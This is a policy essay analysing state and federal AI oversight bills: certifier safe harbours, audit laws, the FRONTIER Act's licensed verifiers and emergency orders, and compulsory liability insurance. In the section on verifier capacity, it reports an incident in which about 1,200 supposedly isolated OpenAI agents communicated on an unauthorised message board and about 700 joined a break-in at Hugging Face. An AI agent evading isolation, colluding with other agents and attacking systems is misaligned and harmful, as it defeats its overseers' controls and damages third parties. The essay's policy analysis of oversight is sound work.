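Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the first bill based on the plan. (In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that promotes it.) The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the version that Senator Jerry McNerney brought to the committee. Under that version, the state attorney general would designate private certifiers, and a certificate would be a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

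That protection was much broader than Ball's safe harbour, because it covered reckless companies and any harm from a certified product, even when nobody had misused it. The committee's example was a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The committee warned that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, since ignorance would help them show they had not intended harm.

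Fathom also told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as certifiers. Philanthropists fund Fathom, and it takes no corporate donations, which gives it some independence from industry. But it was promoting a legal benefit that would have brought it clients. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which seldom have the same interests in a liability bill, both opposed SB 813.

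McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, so a court would assume the developer had taken due care until someone produced evidence to the contrary. This would have helped developers much less than the defence, because the hospital would have to prove carelessness anyway, and the same evidence would overcome the presumption. The committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

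By July 2026, the bill no longer included even the presumption. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a new version with a seven-member state commission that would write both minimum standards and stricter ones. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Legislators then dropped the commission.

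Governor Gavin Newsom signed the reduced bill on September 9, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO may charge market rates to the companies it assesses, but its fee may not depend on the result. No company has to hire an IVO, and the state does not endorse the models that IVOs assess.

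The legal benefit is now a single sentence, under which a company's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. In the hospital's case, the developer could show the jury its audit, and the hospital could reply that the developer ignored a known jailbreak for a month. The Consumer Attorneys had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards, so the sentence may add little to existing law.

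### Virginia, Connecticut and Ohio

As introduced in January, the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) would have required every IVO to get a licence from the state's information technology agency. Each applicant would have proposed its own definition of an acceptable risk and a way to measure it. The agency could have rejected a weak plan, but private bodies would still have had more influence than in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, where government sets the outcome. The agency would have had to revoke an IVO's licence if a model verified by that IVO caused the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent. This version gave verified companies no protection from lawsuits.

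Virginia's legislature turned the bill into a study. Fathom (2026) announced on April 13 that Governor Abigail Spanberger had signed SB 384 and its companion, HB 797, which require the legislature's technology commission to evaluate how an IVO system might work. The final votes were 84 to 14 and 40 to 0. For now, Virginia licenses no IVOs and gives certification no legal benefit.

Connecticut went further and authorised a trial. Legislators first included the trial in a broad AI law, SB 5. HB 5222 then replaced those provisions with a very similar version, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). FastDemocracy reports that HB 5222 became Public Act 26-100 in May. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and BABL AI gives July 1, 2027 as the starting date in SB 5. Companies that pass get what Fathom calls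 "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits, which is much weaker than immunity. A University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the results and recommend whether to make the programme permanent.

Ohio's HB 628 is the closest of these bills to Ball's original offer, but it has not become law. The attorney general would license IVOs, and courts would presume that a verified company was not liable (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). The presumption would apply only to risks that the IVO was licensed to verify and had checked. For example, a cybersecurity certificate would not protect a chatbot company from a claim that its product had encouraged a suicide.

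The Ohio presumption would be far harder to overcome than California's abandoned one. An injured person would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". They would have to prove that one of several listed kinds of misconduct had caused the injury. The list includes recklessness, misleading the IVO and ignoring its orders, but not ordinary carelessness.

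The hospital could still win if the developer had hidden the jailbreak from its IVO in breach of the IVO's disclosure rules, but the hospital would need the developer's internal records to prove this. If the developer had reported the jailbreak but was slow to fix it, the hospital would probably lose unless the IVO had ordered a faster fix.

Fathom testified for the bill at a hearing in March 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*. The bill was still in the House technology committee in July, according to FastDemocracy's *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations*. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects it to affect very few lawsuits at first because the technology is so new.

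### From disclosure to compulsory audits

While these bills were pending, California and New York passed laws that require the largest developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires each of these developers to publish and follow a safety framework, send summaries of its risk assessments to the state, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows much the same model.

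California and New York both considered requiring audits but did not keep the requirement. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have had an outside auditor check each year whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Without audits, officials in both states depend mostly on what developers and whistleblowers tell them.

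Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Wilson Sonsini.

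The developer chooses the auditor and must provide all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its public documents. The framework has to cover the risks of internal use, so the audit should too. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the report itself. This is a big improvement on the White House accord, under which the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board.

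But, as under the accord, a developer could pass an audit by keeping weak promises. If the hospital's developer had promised to fix serious jailbreaks within a week, the auditor should report the month's delay, but if it had promised only to act in good time, the auditor might find nothing wrong. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and hardly any exist for AI. In a letter about a California bill, four industry groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in avoiding audits, but Fathom, which wants more audits, also concedes that the market has not developed at scale.

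The penalties are small, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of revenue, while the EU could fine the same company up to 3%. An embarrassing audit summary might worry the developer more than the fine. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40% of the American AI market, so developers are unlikely to leave these states to avoid the rules.

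### California's register of auditors

California has started by regulating AI auditors through AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 813. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits that companies need in order to comply with California law. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general.

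Auditors may not discuss or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months after the audit, but legislators removed that rule, so an auditor could apparently join the company as soon as the audit ends. Dropping the wait makes it easier for auditors to find work, but it also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with a possible employer.

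The register may get little use at first, because as of July 2026 California had not enacted any law, including SB 53, that required an independent AI audit. Illinois will require audits a year before California has to open its register. The two laws would work well together if Illinois made developers choose auditors from a register like California's.

| | Ball's framework | California's SB 813 | Illinois's SB 315 |
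|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The certifier | The IVO proposes methods; the state sets criteria for IVOs | The developer, within limits set by law |
| Who examines? | A private certifier, if the developer opts in | An IVO, if the company hires one | An independent auditor every year |
| Who pays? | Probably the developer | The company assessed | The developer |
| Who can stop a model? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
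| Who reviews the examiner? | A government commission | The Government Operations Agency | The attorney general can read the audit |

### Whether legal protection should wait for evidence

Nobody has yet shown that certified AI products cause less harm than uncertified ones. Supporters of a safe harbour reply that evidence will come only after certifiers have clients, and that companies need a reason to become clients. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a February 2026 workshop, reports weak demand from industry and hesitant investors. Ball expects that lawmakers could set numerical targets for certifiers once they have data on real incidents.

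Companies may have enough reason to join without a safe harbour. Ball suggests that a state-backed certificate could matter more to developers than an ordinary fine, because their business customers care about reputation. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* makes protection from lawsuits optional. A legislature can also create demand by requiring audits, as Illinois has done in a law that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported.

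The tests are also too weak to justify taking away an injured person's claim. Participants in Fathom's workshop pointed out that evaluators typically try a handful of prompts, but some failures appear only after hundreds of exchanges with a user. Evaluators also tend to look for harms they already know how to measure. If a certifier misses a danger under a strong safe harbour, the hospital bears the loss, even though it had no say in choosing the certifier.

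Connecticut's trial could provide some evidence, but it will be hard to interpret. If careful companies volunteer and careless ones stay out, certified products will look safer even if the IVOs did nothing. The state could reduce this problem by accepting a random half of the volunteers first and comparing them with the half that had to wait. Even then, a good result might not apply to companies with immunity, because people can still sue the companies in the trial, and those companies might take less care once they had immunity.

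The better order is to let courts consider audits as evidence now, as California does, and grant stronger protection later, only for risks where certification has a good record. Ohio's idea of tying protection to specific risks would help. Certifiers of chatbots and driving software could build such a record much sooner than certifiers that guard against rare catastrophes. One possible compromise, included in Ball's paper, is to limit the safe harbour to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. Developers would then remain liable for the largest disasters, but the hospital would still have to bear its $10 million loss.

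## The FRONTIER Act: federally licensed verifiers and emergency orders

Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer keeps its own promises. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would also make the largest developers hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether those promises are good enough. The bill would let the commerce secretary stop a model in an emergency, and it would take away much of the states' power over the same risks. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

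### Three tiers of developer

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Later training, such as fine-tuning, counts towards the total. A developer's duties under the bill depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, including those of its affiliates.

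| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, pass a yearly compliance audit, register, and report the risks of internal use every three months |
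| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier |

A company moves up a tier only if it meets both the revenue and the spending test. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it sells anything. With no revenue, it would not count as large, so it would need neither a framework nor an audit. If only its employees used its models, it would not have to publish reports on them either, because that duty begins when outsiders get access. It would still have to report incidents. King would put a company in the top tier if it met either test, which would close most of this gap.

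### The audit and the assessment

In the yearly compliance audit, a third party checks whether a large developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework. The auditor needs relevant experience but no federal licence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

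The verifier assesses whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate, including for models it uses internally. Suppose the framework allows 60 days to fix a serious jailbreak, and criminals use the jailbreak to attack a hospital after 30 days. The auditor would find that the developer had followed its framework, but the verifier could report that 60 days is too long. King compares the audit to checking that a student has answered the essay question, and the assessment to judging the argument.

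The developer must give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer may impose only narrow security rules, and the verifier must report anything that limited its work. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes to a finished report before officials see it. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will respond to the recommended fixes, and the verifier has seven days to say whether the response is good enough.

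If new information overturns an earlier finding, the verifier must file another report within seven days. This partly addresses the warning in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. But a developer can release a model without waiting for any assessment, and the bill does not clearly require the developer to make the fixes. One clause calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but it appears among the rules for verifiers and may apply only to them. A developer could therefore get a bad assessment, publish the summary and keep selling the model.

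The fines are for breaking the rules of the process, such as by denying access or lying about a planned fix. They can reach $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasts a full year could cost $365 million, about 1.8% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in sales. Illinois's maximum fine is $3 million per violation. State attorneys general who opt in to the federal system could also sue.

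### How a verifier gets and loses its licence

A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would license the verifiers. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, staff qualifications, subcontractors and method of keeping up with new models. Before granting a licence, the under secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. This system is close to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market, except that verifiers would recommend changes instead of ordering them.

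The under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was misleading, if it seriously departed from that plan, if its methods have become obsolete, or if it has lost its independence. A verifier also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a good enough fix that the developer failed to make.

That exception gives verifiers the right incentive, because they lose their licences for what they missed rather than for what their clients did. In Bova and colleagues' model, payments that worked this way encouraged private regulators to invest in better tests. But a nervous verifier might report every weakness it could imagine, and officials might then overlook the serious ones.

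A careless verifier could lose almost nothing except its licence. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only over deaths or serious injuries, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of "willful misconduct". A power company that lost $2 billion because a verifier had been careless could not sue it. Few organisations would take the work without some immunity, since one such claim could bankrupt them, but the bill could have capped their liability instead of nearly abolishing it. The bill gives developers no safe harbour, so the power company could still sue the developer under state law.

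### When benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

The verifier must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as safeguards good enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A risk is catastrophic if the model could, in a single incident, help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model does so by helping with a weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or by escaping control.

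The standard could permit a great deal of danger. The following table uses invented figures and assumes that a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year and that each life is worth $10 million. Dividing the benefits by the harm from a disaster gives the highest yearly chance of that disaster at which the model would still pass.

| Invented disaster | Harm | Highest chance permitted per year |
|---|---|---|
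| Attack on a power grid | $100 billion | 1 in 5 |
| Epidemic that kills 1 million people | $10 trillion | 1 in 500 |
| Extinction of 8 billion people | $80,000 trillion | 1 in 4 million |

Few people would accept a one-in-five chance each year of losing a power grid. The limit for the epidemic is not much more reassuring once there are several models. If ten models each had a separate 1-in-500 chance a year of causing one, the chance of at least one epidemic within ten years would be about 18%. The permitted risk also rises with a model's benefits. If those were $200 billion a year, the developer could run a 1-in-50 risk, even though many of the victims might never have used the model.

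A second problem is that the test compares only total benefits with total risk, so a model can pass even when another safeguard would be worth its cost. Suppose the model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing the epidemic. The expected harm is $10 billion, less than the $20 billion in benefits, so the model passes. A new safeguard costing $50 million a year would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 and prevent $9 billion in expected harm. The safeguard is clearly worth adding, but the bill's definition does not require it. Sunstein's commission would probably require it, because it would weigh the costs and benefits of each rule.

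Smaller harms do not count. A hundred separate cyberattacks costing $20 million each would do $2 billion in damage, but none would be a catastrophe under the bill.

Supporters see the broad standard as a strength because verifiers can update their methods as models change. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues in *What They're Saying*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, that freezing perfect rules in place would not work. Fathom might become a verifier, so it has an interest in the bill, but the point is fair. The under secretary must write minimum requirements for assessments, and could use them to demand every safeguard that is worth its cost and to set a maximum probability for the worst disasters. Putting both in the statute would be safer, because a later under secretary could repeal the rules.

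### Emergency orders

If a verifier concludes that a model's poor safeguards pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without a referral, which avoids the weakness in Anthropic's June framework, under which an agency might have to wait for someone else's finding. An emergency order can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, and normally covers modified versions too.

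The secretary can begin with a provisional order, which is based on a preliminary judgement and lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order must describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them.

If the secretary issues a provisional order on May 1, the developer has until May 11 to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the secretary has until June 10 to decide. The department must show the developer its information and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the department would be judging its own case, because the secretary or an official the secretary chooses runs the hearing.

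The provisional order would expire on June 15 unless the secretary replaced it with a final one, which would require a written finding with facts and reasons. A final order issued on June 12 would last 90 days, until September 10. The secretary could renew it without limit, but each renewal would need a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

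The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which must handle the case quickly. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, and the court can overturn it only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. No court can review a provisional order before there is a final one, except on constitutional grounds.

Commerce's controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Under the bill, the secretary could have imposed a provisional order for the same period, lifted it, and never had to defend it in an ordinary lawsuit. Still, Anthropic would have received the reasons in writing, and congressional committees a copy within three days. The secretary would have had to publish the decision to lift the order, with redactions if needed, but not the provisional order itself. Letting a judge review provisional orders after a week or two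 would be a simple improvement.

The word "imminent" also limits the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A model that creates such a chance today arguably poses a present risk, even if nobody expects an attack soon. Under this reading, the secretary could stop a model that had failed its assessment, which no other part of the bill clearly allows. The secretary could also stop one that had passed, because the emergency power does not depend on whether benefits outweigh risks.

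The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If officials used that risk to justify an export-control letter like the one in June, the developer could challenge the letter in court. But officials could give another reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign intelligence services, and argue that the limit did not apply.

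### What changed after the June draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on June 4. The July bill keeps only part of it. Comparing the bill's text with the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan shows the main differences.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
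| Regulator | CAISI, under a director chosen by the commerce secretary | A new under secretary chosen by the commerce secretary |
| Money | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | Fees to cover registration |
| Who must hire a licensed verifier | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Only the top tier |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | None listed | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 |
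| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
| Pre-emption | State laws on model development, for three years | State rules on three subjects, with no end date |

The June draft drew opposition from several sides. The Washington Examiner reported that NetChoice, an industry group, feared the bill would expose companies' trade secrets, while two union leaders called it a giveaway to the industry. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft could not be the basis for a productive dialogue.

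The July version persuaded some critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called the draft "net-negative as written", but he called the July version the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the broad pre-emption, now supports the bill, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office.

Faster incident reports and emergency orders are clear improvements. Dropping the whistleblower protections is harder to defend, because the bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially but would not stop a company from firing an employee who did so.

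### An office without a budget

The whole system depends on an under secretary whose job the bill creates in a single sentence of its definitions. The commerce secretary would appoint this person without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need. The bill sets no term and doesn't protect the under secretary from dismissal. *Trump v. Slaughter* left open whether Congress can protect officials who work under an agency's head, so sponsors who wanted a more independent under secretary could have tried to include that protection.

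In an emergency, the secretary must consult the under secretary but does not need the under secretary's agreement. The bill has rules to keep verifiers independent of the AI industry but adds none for the secretary. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced the department's decisions about a major Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

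Within 180 days, the under secretary would have to write rules for safety frameworks, for verifiers and for deciding which changes to a model need a new report. The office would also review every incident report from a developer. The July bill authorises no money for this work and limits fees to the cost of registration. The June draft would have raised CAISI's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and let it pay experts more than normal government salaries. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned at the time of the June draft that the law would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it, a concern that applies more strongly to the July bill because it lacks that funding.

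King replies that CAISI could supply shared testing methods without being the regulator, and wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI. This division of work could succeed only if both offices have funding. The under secretary needs enough scientists to recognise a weak verifier, but the bill does not provide for them.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The under secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but may not lower them. Raising the computing threshold makes sense if ordinary models pass 10^26 operations without becoming dangerous. But developers also learn to get the same abilities from less computing power. Suppose a dangerous model needs 3 × 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. After one year it would need 10^26, which is not above the threshold, so a developer could train it without having to report on it.

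The bill requires the under secretary to set the threshold at the level that best covers the models posing catastrophic risks, which might sometimes mean lowering it. King would allow the threshold to be raised or lowered, or add a test of what a model can do. The test is the better idea, since it would also cover a model that became more dangerous by computing for longer when it answers.

### Are there enough verifiers?

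Very large developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, so they might pick lenient ones. King replies, much as Hadfield and Clark do, that the threat of losing a licence would keep verifiers rigorous. Under this bill, however, that threat depends on an unfunded office.

The bill's payment rules also have a gap. They bar compliance auditors from taking fees that depend on the result, but the section on verifiers does not repeat the ban. The under secretary could add it through the conflict-of-interest rules, and could also require some form of random assignment. Congress could do this more securely by adding a sentence or two to the bill.

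Even if verifiers are honest, there may be too few of them. Hendrix lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies that the June draft would have covered, and the top tier would probably include much the same group. If each company needed a team of 30 specialists in biology, computer security, AI and corporate governance, the verifiers would need 150 people, more than three times the size of the EU's original AI safety unit. King hopes to attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance experts and staff from government safety institutes. But many of the engineers may still own shares in their old employers, and would have to sell them or avoid cases involving those companies.

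The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which produced *Frontier AI Auditing*, studies how outsiders could examine developers using confidential information. It calls the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wants clearer auditing provisions. Its work gives verifiers a method to start from, but they would still need enough staff to apply it at five companies at once.

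METR has more practical experience. In August 2026, it published an investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. A small nonprofit can evidently reconstruct a complicated incident quickly, but the bill would also require continuous checks of a company's biological safeguards, security and management. METR relies on developers for early access and computing credits, which might disqualify it from a licence.

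Subcontracting would help by letting specialists divide the work. METR could study how agents behave and a biology laboratory could test for weapons risks, while one licensed verifier was responsible for the whole assessment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent.

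The starting date could still cause problems. Developers would have to hire a verifier one year after the under secretary first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement", so licensing a single small verifier with room for one client would set the deadline for all of them. If no others appeared, four of the five developers might have no one to hire, and the under secretary would be under pressure to license weak applicants. It would be better to start with one or two developers and add the rest as the number of good verifiers grew. There are probably enough experts for a serious trial, but not for rigorous, continuous assessment of every very large developer.

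### Pre-emption

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets.

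The clause is less clear than the summary. It forbids a state to "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes new obligations. "New" could mean duties created after the federal law, in which case the three existing state laws would survive, or duties beyond those in the federal law. King describes the clause as covering new state rules. A court would have to settle the meaning, and a developer might refuse to obey the state laws in the meantime.

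If the clause did cancel the existing state laws, it could leave a long gap before federal requirements replaced them. If Congress enacted the July text on March 1, 2027, the state laws would lose their force immediately, because the clause has no delayed starting date. Federal rules for frameworks would be due in late August, and developers would not need a framework or an audit until March 2028. If the under secretary issued the first suitable licence that month, the largest developers would have until March 2029 to hire a verifier. Illinois's audits would otherwise have begun in January 2028. AVERI wants the state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, which would close the gap with few drawbacks.

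Technology companies have a reasonable case for one national rule. At a debate on December 1, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned that states could define AI products differently and that conflicting rules would be especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The concern about small businesses barely applies to this bill, because few small businesses train frontier models. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued at the same event that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

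States can also act when the federal government does not. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the earlier draft's three-year freeze, warning that companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The July clause is much narrower, but it never expires, so Congress would have no deadline to fix the federal system if it failed.

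Trahan has since moved towards the states' position. On November 19, she released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Ten days later, she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that somebody would have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours but cover fewer kinds of incident than the federal law does. The bill could avoid many such disputes by requiring that the laws be compared one duty at a time.

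### The end of the Congress

The House sent the bill to its energy and science committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will expire if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Trahan and Obernolte would then have to reintroduce it under a new number, and the committees would start over.

The new Congress should be friendlier to the idea, but Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan's Republican partner, Obernolte, has not agreed to the revised version and that she may go ahead without him. Besides changing pre-emption, her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build better ones.

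Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They could pass the bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Trump, who considers existing powers adequate, could also veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Trahan would therefore need Republican votes for a bill that no longer gives industry the single national rule it wanted.

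## Compulsory insurance as a form of regulation

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance, which covers harm that the policyholder does to other people. If a dangerous model caused damage, the insurer would have to pay for it, whereas a verifier that approved the model under the FRONTIER Act could lose its licence but would hardly ever have to pay. Weil is a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, which published the article.

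### How an insurer regulates

Before an insurer covers a factory, it may send an engineer to inspect the boilers. It then sets the premium according to the risk. It can make the owner pay the first part of any loss, demand repairs, inspect again during the year and refuse to renew the policy. It can also refuse to pay a claim if the owner broke the policy's conditions. A regulator has similar powers, but the insurer gets them from a contract. If the law makes insurance compulsory, a factory that nobody will insure has to close.

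Insurance can also make people careless, because somebody else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance prevents harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this carelessness. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurer. The company did not fund the research, but compulsory insurance would help its industry.

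### The proposal for required cover

Weil objects to hired verifiers mainly because developers choose and pay them, and the verifiers lose little when they are wrong. An insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the client if it charges too much. The insurer's money is also at risk for as long as the policy runs, so it has a reason to keep watching a developer after approving it. It could employ the same specialists a verifier would, or hire an independent firm to do the testing.

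The government would set the minimum cover for different activities and check that insurers could pay their claims. Policies would normally last a year and cover all of a developer's operations. Starting a large training run or deciding to publish a model's weights would trigger a new assessment. Insurers would charge more when they could not tell how risky a developer was, so developers would have a reason to give testers better access. Developers would get no safe harbour in return. Weil thinks Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to add the requirement.

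An insurer's own money is a better incentive than a verifier's reputation, but it works poorly for rare events. Like a lenient private regulator, a careless insurer could easily go ten years without a disaster that exposed its mistake. The managers who sold the policy may have left before one happens. Trout cites a suggestion that underwriters sometimes charge too little to win business and leave the losses to their successors.

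### How a premium changes a safety decision

Suppose a start-up with $2 billion in assets has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing a $20 billion disaster. A safety programme costing $80 million a year would halve that chance and prevent an average of $100 million in harm a year, which is more than it costs. But the start-up cannot lose more than its $2 billion, so the programme saves it an average of only $10 million a year, and it decides not to pay. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because a court cannot make it pay more than it has.

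The table compares this with other cases, assuming that insurers cover the whole liability and charge the average loss they expect, with nothing added for costs or profit.

| Case | Yearly cost of the risk without the programme | With the programme | Developer's saving | Does the $80 million programme pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion in assets, no insurance | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | No |
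| $20 billion of cover, and the insurer can check the programme | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million | Yes |
| The same, but the law caps liability at $10 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | No |
| $20 billion of cover, but the insurer cannot check | $200 million | $200 million | None | No |
| $300 billion in assets, no insurance | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million | Yes |

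With full cover, the start-up pays a yearly premium for a disaster it could never afford, so spending on safety becomes worthwhile. The cap makes insurance cheaper but halves the financial reward for safety. If the insurer cannot check the safety programme, the start-up has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. The insurer could make the programme a condition of cover, but it would still need a way to check that the start-up was following it.

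### When insurers reduce risk

A company with $300 billion in assets would pay for the programme anyway. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and finds that a bill of that size would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Weil's argument about judgment-proof developers therefore applies better to younger companies, or to losses far above $20 billion.

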